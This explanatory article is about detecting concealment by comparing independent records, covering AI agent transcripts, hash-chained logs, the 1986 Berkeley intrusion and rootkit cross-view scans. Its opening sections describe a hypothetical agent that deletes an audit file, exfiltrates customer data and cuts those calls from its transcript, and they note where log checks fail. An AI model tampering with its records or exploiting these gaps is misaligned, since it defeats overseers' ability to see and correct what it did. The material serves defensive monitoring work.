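# Cross-checking independent records to catch agents covering their tracks

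## What it means to check one record against another

A cross-check compares two or more records of the same events. Accountants call this reconciliation, and a familiar example is checking receipts against a bank statement. Most cross-checks look for honest mistakes, but they can also catch concealment. Someone who has taken money, broken into a computer or disobeyed an instruction may be able to change one record of it but not a second record held by a bank or on another machine. The resulting disagreement between the records is evidence that one was changed.

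Here, an *actor* is the person, program or AI agent whose actions the records describe and who may want to hide them. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a browser. A record is *independent* if the actor cannot change the system that writes and stores it, and if its content is not copied from the record being checked. The documented cases come from intrusion detection, where administrators compare different accounts of a computer's activity; from finance, where auditors compare a firm's books with outside statements; and, more recently, from tests of AI agents. Independent records are scarce in AI agent testing. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen software frameworks for running agents and found that in every one, only the program that drives the agent writes the record.

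### One deletion and one upload

In a hypothetical case, a company sets an AI agent to tidy a folder on one of its servers. Partway through, the agent deletes an audit file that nobody asked it to touch, and half a minute later sends the customer list to an address outside the company. Three records cover the episode.

The *transcript* is the stored sequence of the agent's reasoning, its tool calls (requests to run a command or use a service) and their outputs. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the files that OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, leaves on a disk. For each tool call, the files record the tool's name, a unique identifier and the arguments, followed by a result with the same identifier, the output, an error flag and a time. The files may also contain the model's reasoning, though for some commercial models they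 contain only the summary that the provider chose to release.

The server's operating system keeps the *process log*, which has a line for each program that starts. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) lists typical fields in a Linux journal, including the time, the process number, the user account, the program's path and the command line. The *connection log* comes from a firewall, a separate machine that all traffic to the outside must pass through. It records times, addresses and amounts of data, but no file names.

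| | Transcript | Process log | Connection log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | the program that drives the agent | the server's operating system | the firewall |
| Deletion, 14:02:07 | call 17: delete `audit-q3.csv`; succeeded | process 4411, account `agent`, `rm audit-q3.csv` | no entry |
| Upload, 14:02:31 | call 18: send `customers.csv` to 203.0.113.40; succeeded | process 4415, account `agent`, upload command with file name and address | server to 203.0.113.40, 6.2 MB |

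The firewall has no line for the deletion and should have none, because deleting a file sends nothing over the network.

Suppose the agent can write to the folder that holds its transcript, and it deletes calls 17 and 18. What remains reads as an uneventful clean-up, and even a careful reader may well miss the cut. Dai and colleagues carefully altered 115 agent records in one place each and showed every copy to three human annotators. The majority flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones. But two lines in the process log, and the firewall's line for the upload, now have no matching entry in the transcript.

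### Pairing the entries

To tell that an entry in one record has no counterpart in another, the comparer needs a *matching key*, a detail that pairs entries across the two records. The best key is an identifier that appears in both. OpenClaw keeps a runtime log separate from its transcripts, with the same identifier for each tool call in both. Gruber and Hilgert treat a call that appears in the log but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering. This check is weak against an agent with full access to the machine, because the same program writes both files to the same disk and its clean-up routine deletes logs more than 24 hours old.

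A key for matching records is stronger when each system that writes a record computes the key separately. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a case in which a firm requires a person to approve every document that an agent emails to outsiders. An authorization server logs the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logs the sending at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment link the three records. The gateway computes the fingerprint from the file it delivers, so if the agent swapped the document after the approval, the fingerprints would not match.

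Often the two records share no identifier, as with the transcript and the firewall above, so the comparer has to match entries by file names, addresses and times. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that links a model's replies to what the operating system then does. It relies on three clues: which program started which, a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and any file name or address that appears in both records. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to read the machine's password file and send it to an outside server. The tool reduced 521 events to 37 and recovered the whole chain, from the web page to the upload. Such loose matching will sometimes pair the wrong entries or miss the right ones, and the resulting false alarms cause problems of their own.

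### Three ways a record can mislead

When the agent cut calls 17 and 18 out of its transcript, it altered a record that had been accurate. Editing a line, for example to change the name of the deleted file, would do the same. In both cases an accurate version existed for a while, and somebody might have kept a copy.

An entry can also be *false at source*, meaning that it was untrue when written and has not been altered since. This would have happened if the program that drives the agent had logged call 17 as "list the folder" while running the deletion. Even the earliest copy of the transcript would repeat the falsehood, so the comparer needs a record that got the fact by another route. Dai and colleagues tested a case in which a small piece of software changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before either the model or the transcript received it. The false result therefore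 also appeared in an outside log of the model's traffic. But the operating system had logged the exit code, the number with which a program reports success or failure when it finishes. Checking the exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which there was a failure to disguise, and raised no alarms in 14 control runs.

Finally, an event may leave no entry at all, even when no one is trying to hide it. SWE-agent, a widely used research program for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that, for this and one other reason, tool calls were missing from its records on 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, although the records looked complete and orderly.

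Nobody can tell from a single record whether a missing entry was removed or never written. The difference matters because the most common protection for logs guards against later removal but not against an event never being recorded.

### What a hash chain can expose

That protection is the hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Change one character of the data and the fingerprint changes, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain every entry carries the fingerprint of the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, gives a typical recipe. Row *n* of the log stores its number, the previous row's hash and its own hash:

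*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, content of row *n*)

where H is the standard function SHA-256. A verifier starts at the first row and recomputes everything. If somebody has edited row 17, its content no longer fits *h*₁₇. If the editor repairs *h*₁₇ too, row 18 fails, because the old *h*₁₇ went into *h*₁₈, and so on down to the end of the log.

An editor who controls the whole file can simply carry on to the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, is candid about this: whoever administers the log can rewrite it from any point and recompute the chain. The same person can also cut off the last entries, since every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The remedy is to lodge the latest fingerprint and the number of entries with somebody else. So the chain does not remove the need for an independent record. It shrinks that record to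 a fingerprint and a count, which is still a great convenience. (The public logs of website certificates use a branching relative of the chain, the Merkle tree.)

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect the log entries a machine wrote before a break-in. The machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted computer. It seals each entry with the current key, replaces that key with its hash, and destroys the old one. An intruder who arrives later finds only the current key and cannot run the hash backwards to recover earlier keys, so he can delete earlier entries but cannot forge replacements. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that the intruder controls what the machine writes after the takeover, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent it. Preventing deletion requires something like a paper printout.

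Hash chains and sequence numbers protect entries only after they reach the log. A chain computed over a false entry is still valid, and an event that never reached the log leaves no gap in the numbering. Dai and colleagues showed this by adding a hash chain to the log kept by aider, a coding program, and then making aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but a ledger of the model's traffic, kept outside the program, exposed the false record every time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system for agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

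Zhao proves that no method of sealing an agent's log can reveal an action the agent never logged. Suppose that in one history the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with permission, and that in another it also sends *c* without permission and doesn't log it. The log is the same in both histories, including the signatures, so any check that uses only the log must give the same result for both. If that result is "every email had permission", it is wrong for the second history.

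### How many records are enough

A trusted comparer is someone outside the actor's control who receives every record as it stands and compares them honestly. If the actor may have altered up to *f* records of an event and the others are accurate, *f* + 1 records are enough for the comparer to detect a false version, because at least one record is intact and will contradict it. With 2*f* + 1 records, the comparer can also identify the false ones by majority vote, because at least *f* + 1 records are intact, and these agree with one another and outnumber the forgeries. For one altered record, two records are enough for detection and three for identification; for two altered records, the numbers are three and five.

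The majority rule comes from the design of reliable computer services. Schneider (1990), in *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach*, explains that 2*t* + 1 copies of a service give the right answer by majority even if *t* of them fail in arbitrary or malicious ways. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2006), in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, argue for the less demanding aim of detecting faults, which takes *f* + 1 machines when up to *f* are faulty. They put the minimum at 3*f* + 1 when there is no trusted comparer and the machines have to agree among themselves on a correct result while some of them send false information.

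The number of records is counted separately for each event. In the invented case, the deletion left entries in only two records, the process log and the transcript. If the process log shows the deletion and the transcript doesn't, the comparer knows that one of them is wrong but not which one, because somebody may have cut a line from the transcript or added a false one to the process log. The upload left entries in three records, so the two that still show it outweigh the trimmed transcript.

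If the agent has administrator rights on the server, however, it can trim both the transcript and the process log, so *f* rises to 2. Three records still guarantee a disagreement about the upload, but the majority is now false, and anyone who went by majority vote would wrongly reject the firewall log. Knowing which records the agent could alter is more useful than knowing how many records there are. If the agent had no access to the firewall, its log is more credible than the other two records. Similarly, two records are enough to identify the forgery when one of them is known to have been out of the agent's reach. Schneider's rule also assumes that copies fail independently. A *common cause*, meaning a single break-in or shared source that spoils several records at once, can account for all *f* of the failures the rule allows.

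A missing entry counts against a record only if the record should have contained it. In one of Zhao's examples, no approval for an email can be found, but the authorization server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The verdict is therefore "undecidable", and the lost log is a separate finding.

### Which record to start from

If someone looks up each tool call remaining in the trimmed transcript in the process log, they will find a match for every one and may report that the records agree. They will miss the two calls that were cut, because they are looking up only the calls still in the transcript. Looking up each entry of record A in record B reveals only what is missing from B.

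A *completeness check* tests whether every event in one record also appears in the other. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, states that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones, so the auditor has to select from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, an auditor looking for unrecorded sales starts from the shipping documents, and one looking for unrecorded purchases starts from later payments.

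A check from the process log to the transcript needs to be paired with one from the transcript to the log. If the agent had added a tool call to its transcript for a backup it never made, the log would have no entry for the first check to start from, and only the second would find the false entry. In the first large test by Dai and colleagues, comparison with the outside ledger caught 98 of 115 alterations. Of the 17 misses, 15 were in the one record format that they had compared in only one direction, from the ledger to the record.

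An unmatched entry can have several explanations. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Telling these apart requires another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected. If an action bypassed every recorded path, checking the records in either direction won't reveal it, because neither contains an entry for it.

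## Berkeley, 1986: two accounting programs that differed by 75 cents

In August 1986, two accounting programs at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California disagreed by 75 cents. The laboratory charged users for time on its shared computers. One program came with the Unix operating system and logged who had used the computers. The laboratory's staff had written the other, which charged the time to a billing address. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer by training who worked on the computers, traced the discrepancy to a user called "Hunter", as he recounts in his book *The Cuckoo's Egg* (2024 edition).

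According to Stoll's *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988), the discrepancy arose because somebody had set up a new account, Hunter, without a billing address. Its computer time therefore appeared in the usage record but on nobody's bill. Someone who looked up each billable account in the usage record would have found them all and missed Hunter.

An administrator's mistake could have left the same gap, and the laboratory removed the account. Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center, a government body that set standards for secure computers, reported that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of its machines over MILNET, the American military's unclassified network. This second record was much better evidence than the first because it came from a computer that the intruder had only tried to enter, so he could not edit its log.

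A complaint of this kind gives a time and a place of origin, so the obvious next step is to check who was logged in then. This was difficult because the clocks on the laboratory's main systems had drifted by several minutes, which made the accounting files misleading. On a busy machine, an error of a few minutes is enough to point to the wrong user when records are matched by time. A log of local network connections was off by several hours, and at first nobody knew how to read its file format.

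Staff then noticed someone acting as a system manager and trying to modify the accounting records. He had become one through a flaw in Emacs, a text editor with its own mail program. Part of the mail program ran with a system manager's privileges and would move a user's file anywhere, including into the area reserved for the system. The intruder used it to put his own script in place of a utility that the computer ran at regular intervals. When the script ran, it made him a system manager, and he could then alter anything on the machine, including both sets of accounts.

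### Printers on the incoming lines

The laboratory decided to let him stay and to record him from outside the computer. Nobody yet knew which line he was using, so staff attached printers and recorders to all the incoming ports. He came back within a few days, and a printer recorded every key he pressed. The printouts showed that he was connecting through the ports for X.25, a standard for long-distance data networks, so staff then recorded only those lines, capturing traffic in both directions.

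A serial line, the kind that then linked terminals and modems to computers, can feed several receivers at once, so one copy of the signal went to the computer and another to a printer. The computer did not control the printer, so the intruder could not see or stop it, even with a system manager's privileges, and he could not erase paper in another room. Stoll reports that the printers, along with a floppy disk on a nearby computer, captured virtually all of these sessions. A decade later, Schneier and Kelsey thought a paper printout of this kind was necessary to prevent deletion.

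Stoll considered the alternative, a monitoring program inside the operating system, but rejected it. It would have used computing time and slowed other work, and because it needed high privileges, it might have opened new security holes. It would also have warned the intruder that someone was tracking him. The intruder checked who was logged in, disconnected quickly if he saw a system manager, and searched the staff's email for any mention of himself. So the staff discussed the case by telephone and planted a few false messages to make him feel safe.

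Small computers on the incoming lines scanned for the names of accounts the intruder was known to have stolen and paged the operator when one appeared, so the operator could follow the session live. If the intruder began deleting files, the operator could disconnect him. If he was fetching something sensitive, the operator could spoil the transfer with a burst of artificial line noise, which would look like an ordinary fault.

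The printouts covered only what passed through Berkeley, so staff had to infer which sites the intruder entered by other routes. The staff also couldn't tell from his keystrokes where he was sitting.

### Telephone bills and network addresses

To find him, the laboratory needed other organisations' records. Technicians first followed the connection back to Tymnet, a commercial data network, and to one of its dial-up ports in nearby Oakland. With a court order and the telephone company's help, they traced the call to a modem at a defence contractor in McLean, Virginia. Any user of the contractor's internal network could dial out through its modems, and someone who did not know the access code for a distant system could redial the last number.

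The contractor's long-distance bills listed hundreds of short calls all over the United States. The intruder had collected modem numbers and was calling them one by one, trying common account names on any computer that answered, usually at military bases. Stoll and his colleagues matched the calls with other sites' activity logs, much as investigators in 2026 would match Hugging Face's records with OpenAI's. The comparison gave them more dates, times and targets, and showed that the attacks had begun many months before Berkeley noticed anything.

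Unlike the accounts at Berkeley, the telephone bills were independent of the intruder, because a telephone company wrote them for its own purposes. Yet nobody at the contractor did anything about the calls until Berkeley raised the alarm. Several of the military bases had noticed intruders coming in by telephone but had not bothered to trace them. The evidence had existed in at least two places for months, but it became useful only when someone combined it.

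The contractor then restricted its modems, and the intruder reached Berkeley by other links. Tymnet could now supply the full calling address within seconds of an attack, and the addresses led to universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe and to a public dial-up modem in a third German city. At Bremen the intruder had made himself system manager and switched off the accounting. This stopped the university's own record but did not affect the address Tymnet obtained from the network. Once the university understood the problem, it traced his connections to the same city as the dial-up modem.

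There had been earlier hints that he was abroad. When he transferred files, the staff timed how long each acknowledgement took to come back and compared the delays with those for sites at known distances. The delays suggested that he was overseas. He also sometimes chose German passwords. Stoll admits that these clues baffled the team because they were convinced the culprit was a student on the Berkeley campus.

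The intruder's calls were too short for the German technicians to trace to a single telephone. The laboratory therefore invented files about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, and left them where only their owner or a system manager could read them. The intruder found them and read for more than an hour, which gave the technicians time to complete the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the fictitious secretary named in the files to ask for some of the documents. The letter writer must have seen the files or heard about them from someone who had.

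Over ten months the laboratory watched the intruder try about 450 computers and get into more than 30. Tracing him took nearly a year. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* reported in March 1989 that three hackers had been arrested in West Germany and had allegedly sold military passwords and codes to the Soviets.

### How much was luck

The accounting check worked because the intruder made the mistake of creating a new account without a billing address. He was usually more careful. Stoll writes that he disabled accounting and audit trails whenever he could, and that he seemed to prefer stealing old, unused accounts to creating new ones. A stolen account at Berkeley would probably have had a billing address, so the 75 cents would have gone onto a real user's bill and the two programs would have agreed. Only a scientist who checked his computing charges to the cent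 would have had reason to complain. The programs would also have agreed if the intruder had added an address to the new account.

Once the intruder was a system manager, he could also alter both programs, so neither record was independent. An intruder who knew about both could have made them agree. Comparisons made inside one computer generally have this weakness. This intruder evidently overlooked the program that the laboratory had written itself, which he could not have encountered on other Unix machines.

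Somebody still had to investigate the 75-cent difference. Most organisations would reasonably write off a sum that small, because chasing every one costs far more than it recovers. But the sum was a poor guide to how serious the case was, because it reflected how much computer time Hunter had used, which had little to do with what he was doing. Stoll later put the intruder's liability under Californian law at over $100,000, for computing and network time and the cost of tracking him. Stoll also found the police fairly uninterested until someone could show a financial loss.

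It is harder to judge how much depended on this luck. The National Computer Security Center complained soon after the accounting error, and its complaint would probably have started an inquiry by itself. But only five sites ever contacted Berkeley about an attempted break-in. The intruder tried 450 computers, and although about half were unavailable, some 220 could have recorded the attempt. Without the 75-cent discrepancy, the laboratory would have depended on a complaint from one of those five sites, and on its own staff taking it seriously.

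The recording that followed depended much less on chance. The printers would also have recorded a more careful intruder, provided that he came in over the lines they covered and never learned of them. Chance did affect the decision to install the printers, because no one would have installed them without first suspecting a break-in.

### How victims find out today

Victims still often learn of a break-in from somebody else. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on investigations that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, carried out in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of these cases, up from 43% the year before. An outside organisation notified them in 34%, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%. Attackers announce themselves most often in ransomware cases, where they want payment, and they notified the victim in 44% of those.

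In the same investigations, the median *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects him, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was nine days when the victim discovered the intruder and 25 when an outsider did. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote technical jobs under false identities.

Long intrusions make cross-checking harder even if the intruder never tampers with a log. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, an espionage tool that provides hidden access, lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations keep logs for only 90. By the time anyone looks, the entries that would show how the intruder got in have expired. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a companion article, adds that such intruders favour routers and similar network devices, which have little storage and cannot run ordinary security software. Investigators who compare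 records late may therefore have only one record, or none.

Mandiant also describes intruders who wipe logs and falsify the dates on files. It recommends sending log entries to a central store immediately, much as Berkeley did with its printers, so that they survive if an intruder takes control of the machine that wrote them. It also recommends an alarm for when a machine unexpectedly stops sending entries, since an intruder who switches off logging leaves a visible gap in the central store.

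These statistics are at best suggestive evidence about cross-checking, because they don't show whether anyone compared records. In about a third of the cases (34%), an outsider had evidence of the break-in before the victim found any, but the outsider may have come across stolen data for sale. Victims who discovered a break-in themselves may have relied on a virus scanner or an employee's hunch. The categories are also coarse. Berkeley would count as an internal detection because the accounting error came first, although the outside complaint was stronger evidence. The Virginia contractor would count as having been told by an outsider, although it had the telephone bills all along.

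Mandiant thinks the number of espionage and North Korean cases probably explains the longer median. Spies, who try to stay hidden, made up 16% of the groups it observed in 2025, up from 8% in 2024. The longer median doesn't mean that defenders got worse at spotting the same kind of intruder.

A more serious limitation is that the figures cover only intrusions that were discovered and that Mandiant investigated. Undiscovered intrusions are missing, and they could outnumber the rest. In 1996 the Associated Press reported on an inquiry by the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress. Citing Pentagon estimates, the auditors put attempts on military networks at up to 250,000 in a year, with about 65% succeeding, and found that the military detected and reported only about one in 150. The estimate is too old to show the rate today, but if it was roughly right,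 statistics based on reported cases would have covered less than 1% of the total.

Measuring how often a cross-check misses an incident requires a set of incidents whose number is known in advance, such as the alterations Dai and colleagues made themselves.

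## Hidden files found by comparing two views of one computer

Researchers who study rootkits can build such a set by installing known rootkits on a test machine, then count how many a comparison finds. A *rootkit* is software that makes an operating system hide files, running programs or network connections. Intruders use rootkits to stay on a computer unnoticed after breaking in, though some commercial products have used the same techniques.

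Most programs do not read the disk directly. When a user opens a folder, the file browser requests a list of the folder's contents from the operating system. The request and the returned list both pass through several layers of software. A rootkit adds code to one of these layers that removes certain names from the list. The files stay on the disk and still work, but they no longer appear in the folder.

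Any program that gets its list the same way, including most security software, receives the same false answer. Wang, Beck and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster*, installed an antivirus scanner on a machine infected with Hacker Defender, a popular Windows rootkit of the time. Hacker Defender was in the scanner's catalogue of known malware, but the scanner didn't find it.

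### Listing the same files twice

A cross-view comparison looks for a list that does not pass through the rootkit's code. It has four steps:

1. List the files through the normal interface, for example with the Windows command `dir`.
2. List them again from a lower level or from outside the operating system. On a Windows disk, a program can read the Master File Table, the disk's own index of its files.
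3. Cross out every name that appears on both lists.
4. Examine what is left.

A simple version of this check on Unix compares the output of two commands that list the files in a folder, `ls` and `echo *`. `ls` is a separate program that an intruder can replace, while the command shell itself produces the list for `echo *`. A file that appears only in the `echo *` list therefore suggests that `ls` has been altered. The check fails if the rootkit has changed the kernel, the core of the operating system, because both commands depend on it.

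A hidden file is in the disk's index and missing from the normal list, so the completeness check has to start from the index.

Wang and colleagues contrast their method with Tripwire, a tool that compares a computer's files with an earlier snapshot. Tripwire can catch malware that doesn't try to hide, but it also reports the many legitimate changes on a working computer. A cross-view comparison takes both lists at nearly the same time and reports only what is hidden, and legitimate programs rarely hide anything. An earlier report from the same project, *Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Vo and colleagues, 2004), is subtitled "Why It's A Bad Idea For Stealth Software To Hide Files". Wang and colleagues illustrate this in the 2005 paper by running the comparison from inside the antivirus scanner that had missed Hacker Defender. If the rootkit hides its files from the scanner, the comparison exposes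 them, and if it doesn't, the scanner recognises them from its catalogue.

### What GhostBuster found

GhostBuster, which the group built at Microsoft Research, makes these comparisons for files, running processes, the code modules loaded into those processes, and the Registry, where Windows keeps its settings. In the Registry, it checks the entries that make programs start automatically, which most rootkits need to survive a restart. The group tested it on twelve real programs, including rootkits, a commercial keystroke logger and four products sold for hiding private files. These programs intercepted requests at several layers, and GhostBuster found items hidden by all twelve.

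| Hidden items | Programs tested | Time for a scan from inside | False differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 10 | 30 seconds to 7 minutes on seven machines, 38 minutes on an eighth | none |
| Registry entries | 6 | 18 to 63 seconds | one, from corrupted data |
| Processes and modules | 5 | 1 to 5 seconds | none |

One of the twelve, FU, defeated GhostBuster's standard scan. Windows keeps a list of active processes, and FU deletes a process from it. The process keeps running, because Windows doesn't use this list to decide what to run. GhostBuster's lower-level scan read the same list, so the process was missing from both views and comparing them showed no difference. To find it, the group had to add an advanced mode that reads a different structure in the kernel.

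Catching all twelve is a good result, but the group had picked programs known to hide things, so the test doesn't show what share of rootkits in general a comparison would catch.

### A file created between the two scans

The two lists are never made at the same moment, and files are created and deleted in between. Suppose a rootkit is hiding `driver.sys`. The normal listing runs at 9:00:00 and the scan of the disk's index runs at 9:00:40. An antivirus program creates an ordinary log file, `scan.log`, at 9:00:20.

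| File | Normal list, 9:00:00 | Disk index, 9:00:40 | Normal list again, 9:01:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `budget.xls` | present | present | present |
| `driver.sys` | missing | present | missing |
| `scan.log` | missing | present | present |

The first two lists differ by `driver.sys` and `scan.log`, but they don't show which file is hidden and which is new. Repeating the normal listing shows that `scan.log` is new, because it now appears there. But if a program created a temporary file at 9:00:20 and deleted it at 9:01:00, that file would be missing from both normal listings, just as a hidden file would be.

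A longer gap between scans produces more of these false differences. GhostBuster's scans from inside the running system produced none for files. When Wang and colleagues restarted the machines from a clean CD and scanned the disks from there, the false differences were mostly log files and temporary browser files. One machine had seven, which fell to two when the researchers switched off a management service that kept writing files. The others had two or fewer each. The researchers eliminated the false differences by making the normal listing inside a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), shutting it down, and reading its virtual disk from the host computer, so that both scans covered the same disk image.

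A file can also be visible through Windows but missing from the lists read from the disk. Russinovich (2006), in *RootkitRevealer v1.71*, the manual for a free Windows tool that works much like GhostBuster, gives the example of `C:\newfile.txt`, which someone created during a scan. A file deleted during a scan can appear as "Hidden from Windows API", the usual sign of a rootkit. Russinovich advises users to leave the computer idle during a scan and to look for an explanation of every difference. He left out any option to filter the results because a rootkit could exploit it.

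### Sony's copy-protection software

In October 2005 Russinovich was testing a new version of RootkitRevealer on one of his computers when it reported a hidden folder, several hidden device drivers and a hidden program. Because he was careful about what he installed, he would have suspected a bug in his tool if the file names had not looked suspicious. He described what followed in a blog post, *Sony, Rootkits and Digital Rights Management Gone Too Far* (Russinovich, 2005).

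Two other tools, which list running programs and programs set to start automatically, showed nothing unusual. He then looked at the table that Windows uses to direct requests to the kernel. Every entry should point to code inside the kernel, but several pointed to one of the hidden drivers. The driver hid anything whose name began with `$sys$`. He tested this by giving a copy of Notepad a name with that prefix, and the copy disappeared from view.

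The files carried the name of a British company, First 4 Internet, which made copy protection for record labels. Russinovich remembered buying a Sony BMG music CD that would play on a computer only through its own software. When he played it, one of the hidden programs became busy, and he confirmed that it was exchanging messages with the player. He found no way to uninstall the software, and when he deleted it by hand, his CD drive stopped working until he repaired the settings.

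The comparison showed only that something was hiding files. A skilled investigator had to do much more work to find out who had put them there and why. But the scan needed no prior description of the software, unlike an antivirus catalogue, which contains only what somebody has already found.

Russinovich published first, but others may have known about the software before he did. FitzGerald (2005) wrote on a security mailing list the next day that he and others had heard about it a week or so earlier but had promised to keep quiet.

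According to Halderman and Felten's *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, Sony BMG had put the software, called XCP, on 52 titles and more than 4.7 million CDs. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky estimated that there were more than 500,000 installations (Roberts, 2005). Sony BMG recalled the discs and faced class-action lawsuits. It also issued an uninstaller, but Halderman and Felten found that the uninstaller itself opened a serious security hole.

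### Scanning from inside or from outside

A scan from inside is quick and needs no restart, so a company can run it daily on thousands of machines. Its weakness is that the scanner and the rootkit share a kernel. Even when the scanner reads the disk's index directly, the kernel carries out the read, and a rootkit that controls the kernel could alter the result. Russinovich thought this possible in theory but beyond any rootkit he had seen, because the altered index would still have to be consistent.

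Rootkit authors found it easier to attack the scanner. A release note on Microsoft's website describes installations of Hacker Defender on customers' computers that specifically targeted RootkitRevealer. Some malware recognised RootkitRevealer by its file name, so Russinovich made the tool run from a randomly named copy. Wang and colleagues foresaw a similar problem, that a rootkit could hide files from every program except GhostBuster, so they ran their comparison inside every program on the machine.

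Starting the computer from a clean CD avoids this contest because the rootkit isn't running during the scan. It adds only one and a half to three minutes, but someone has to stop work and restart the machine, and the group expected people to do this only occasionally or when already suspicious. A restart also ends every running process, so to examine processes from outside, the researchers had to crash Windows deliberately to make it save its memory to disk. They warned that a future rootkit might remove its traces before the save.

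A virtual machine can be inspected from outside without a restart. A layer of software called the virtual machine monitor, or hypervisor, runs beneath the virtual machines on a physical computer and divides the hardware among them. The hypervisor can read all of a virtual machine's memory, but software inside the virtual machine normally cannot change the hypervisor. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes a prototype called Livewire that used this arrangement.

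Livewire's "lie detector" logs in to the virtual machine, runs ordinary commands that list its processes and network connections, and compares the output with the contents of the machine's memory. The hypervisor can read that memory only as raw bytes, so Livewire needs a detailed description of how that version of the operating system arranges its data. Garfinkel and Rosenblum adapted a Linux crash-analysis program that already had this information.

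Garfinkel and Rosenblum tested Livewire on a Linux virtual machine with publicly available rootkits and other attack programs, restoring the machine to a clean state after each one. The lie detector worked especially well against rootkits, whether they replaced ordinary commands or changed the kernel, because all of them could hide processes. The researchers had worried that the two views would come from different moments, but this caused no false alarms in their tests. They used only a few attacks on one test machine, so the result is weak evidence about how often false alarms would occur on a busy machine.

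A more basic limitation of Livewire is that the rootkit can change the memory that the hypervisor reads, even though it can't reach the hypervisor itself. An intruder who controls the kernel can rearrange its data so that Livewire's description no longer fits, for example by leaving an untouched table in place for Livewire to find while the kernel uses another. The outside record is then false, although nobody has tampered with Livewire. Livewire blocks changes to some sensitive parts of memory, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledge that many others remain open to attack.

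### A less favourable test

Richer, Neale and Osborne (2015), of Australia's defence research organisation, tried the method on a broader selection of rootkits in *On the Effectiveness of Virtualisation Assisted View Comparison for Rootkit Detection*. They built a tool called Linebacker for VMware, a widely used commercial system for running virtual machines. Of 40 publicly available rootkits, they could get 13 to work on Windows XP, and Linebacker detected six of those. Only seven of the 13 installed successfully on Windows 7, and Linebacker detected two of them.

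Most of the missed rootkits left nothing for a comparison to find. Five of the 13 hid no files or processes, and others altered existing files or stored their code outside the file system. Linebacker caught every rootkit that hid new files or processes in the usual places. Its low score therefore mostly reflects how many rootkits avoid this kind of hiding, and is more informative to a defender choosing a tool than GhostBuster's 12 out of 12.

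False differences were a much bigger problem than in the earlier studies. The tests produced thousands of lines of supposedly hidden items, which the researchers had to filter before analysing the results. Some came from the delay between the inside and outside views. Others were processes that had ended but still had records in memory. Many were files that the account used for the inside listing had no permission to see. In a real office, where few machines have a rootkit, almost all such alarms would be false.

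The permission problem is awkward to fix. Richer and colleagues could ignore the folders where these differences usually appear, but a rootkit could then hide there. They could give Linebacker an administrator's password for every machine, but an attacker who broke into Linebacker would then have all the passwords.

The researchers also ran parts of Linebacker for a month on nine virtual machines that colleagues used for office work. While Linebacker copied the disks, users noticed at most a pause of less than a second. Linebacker had to suspend each machine to copy its memory, and some users complained. Preparing the memory of all nine took 20 minutes on average, so the researchers recommended doing it outside working hours.

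### Virtual machines that the hypervisor cannot read

Security tools still commonly inspect virtual machines from the hypervisor. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) divides current tools into those that check a virtual machine at fixed intervals and those that respond to an event inside it, such as a program opening a file. A tool that checks at intervals can miss a process that starts and finishes between two checks.

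Cloud customers who don't want to trust the provider with their data can rent *confidential* virtual machines. The hardware encrypts these machines' memory and prevents the hypervisor from accessing it. This also blocks any inspection software running in the hypervisor, while a rootkit that gets in over the network can still hide.

Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose RealmEye, which inspects confidential virtual machines on Arm processors. It runs in the small trusted layer that manages these machines, which neither they nor the hypervisor can alter. RealmEye reads the kernel's list of processes directly from memory and sends the encrypted result to the machine's owner. 00SEVen, a system for AMD processors, instead places its inspector inside the virtual machine, at a privilege level that the operating system cannot access.

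The researchers tested RealmEye with Diamorphine, an open-source Linux rootkit. When they used Diamorphine to hide a running process, the usual commands no longer listed it, but RealmEye still reported its name and process ID. On a clean machine, RealmEye's list matched the ordinary one. The virtual machine is frozen while RealmEye reads its memory, so nothing can change during the scan. But the ordinary list must be taken while the machine is running, so a process could still start or end after one list is taken and before the other.

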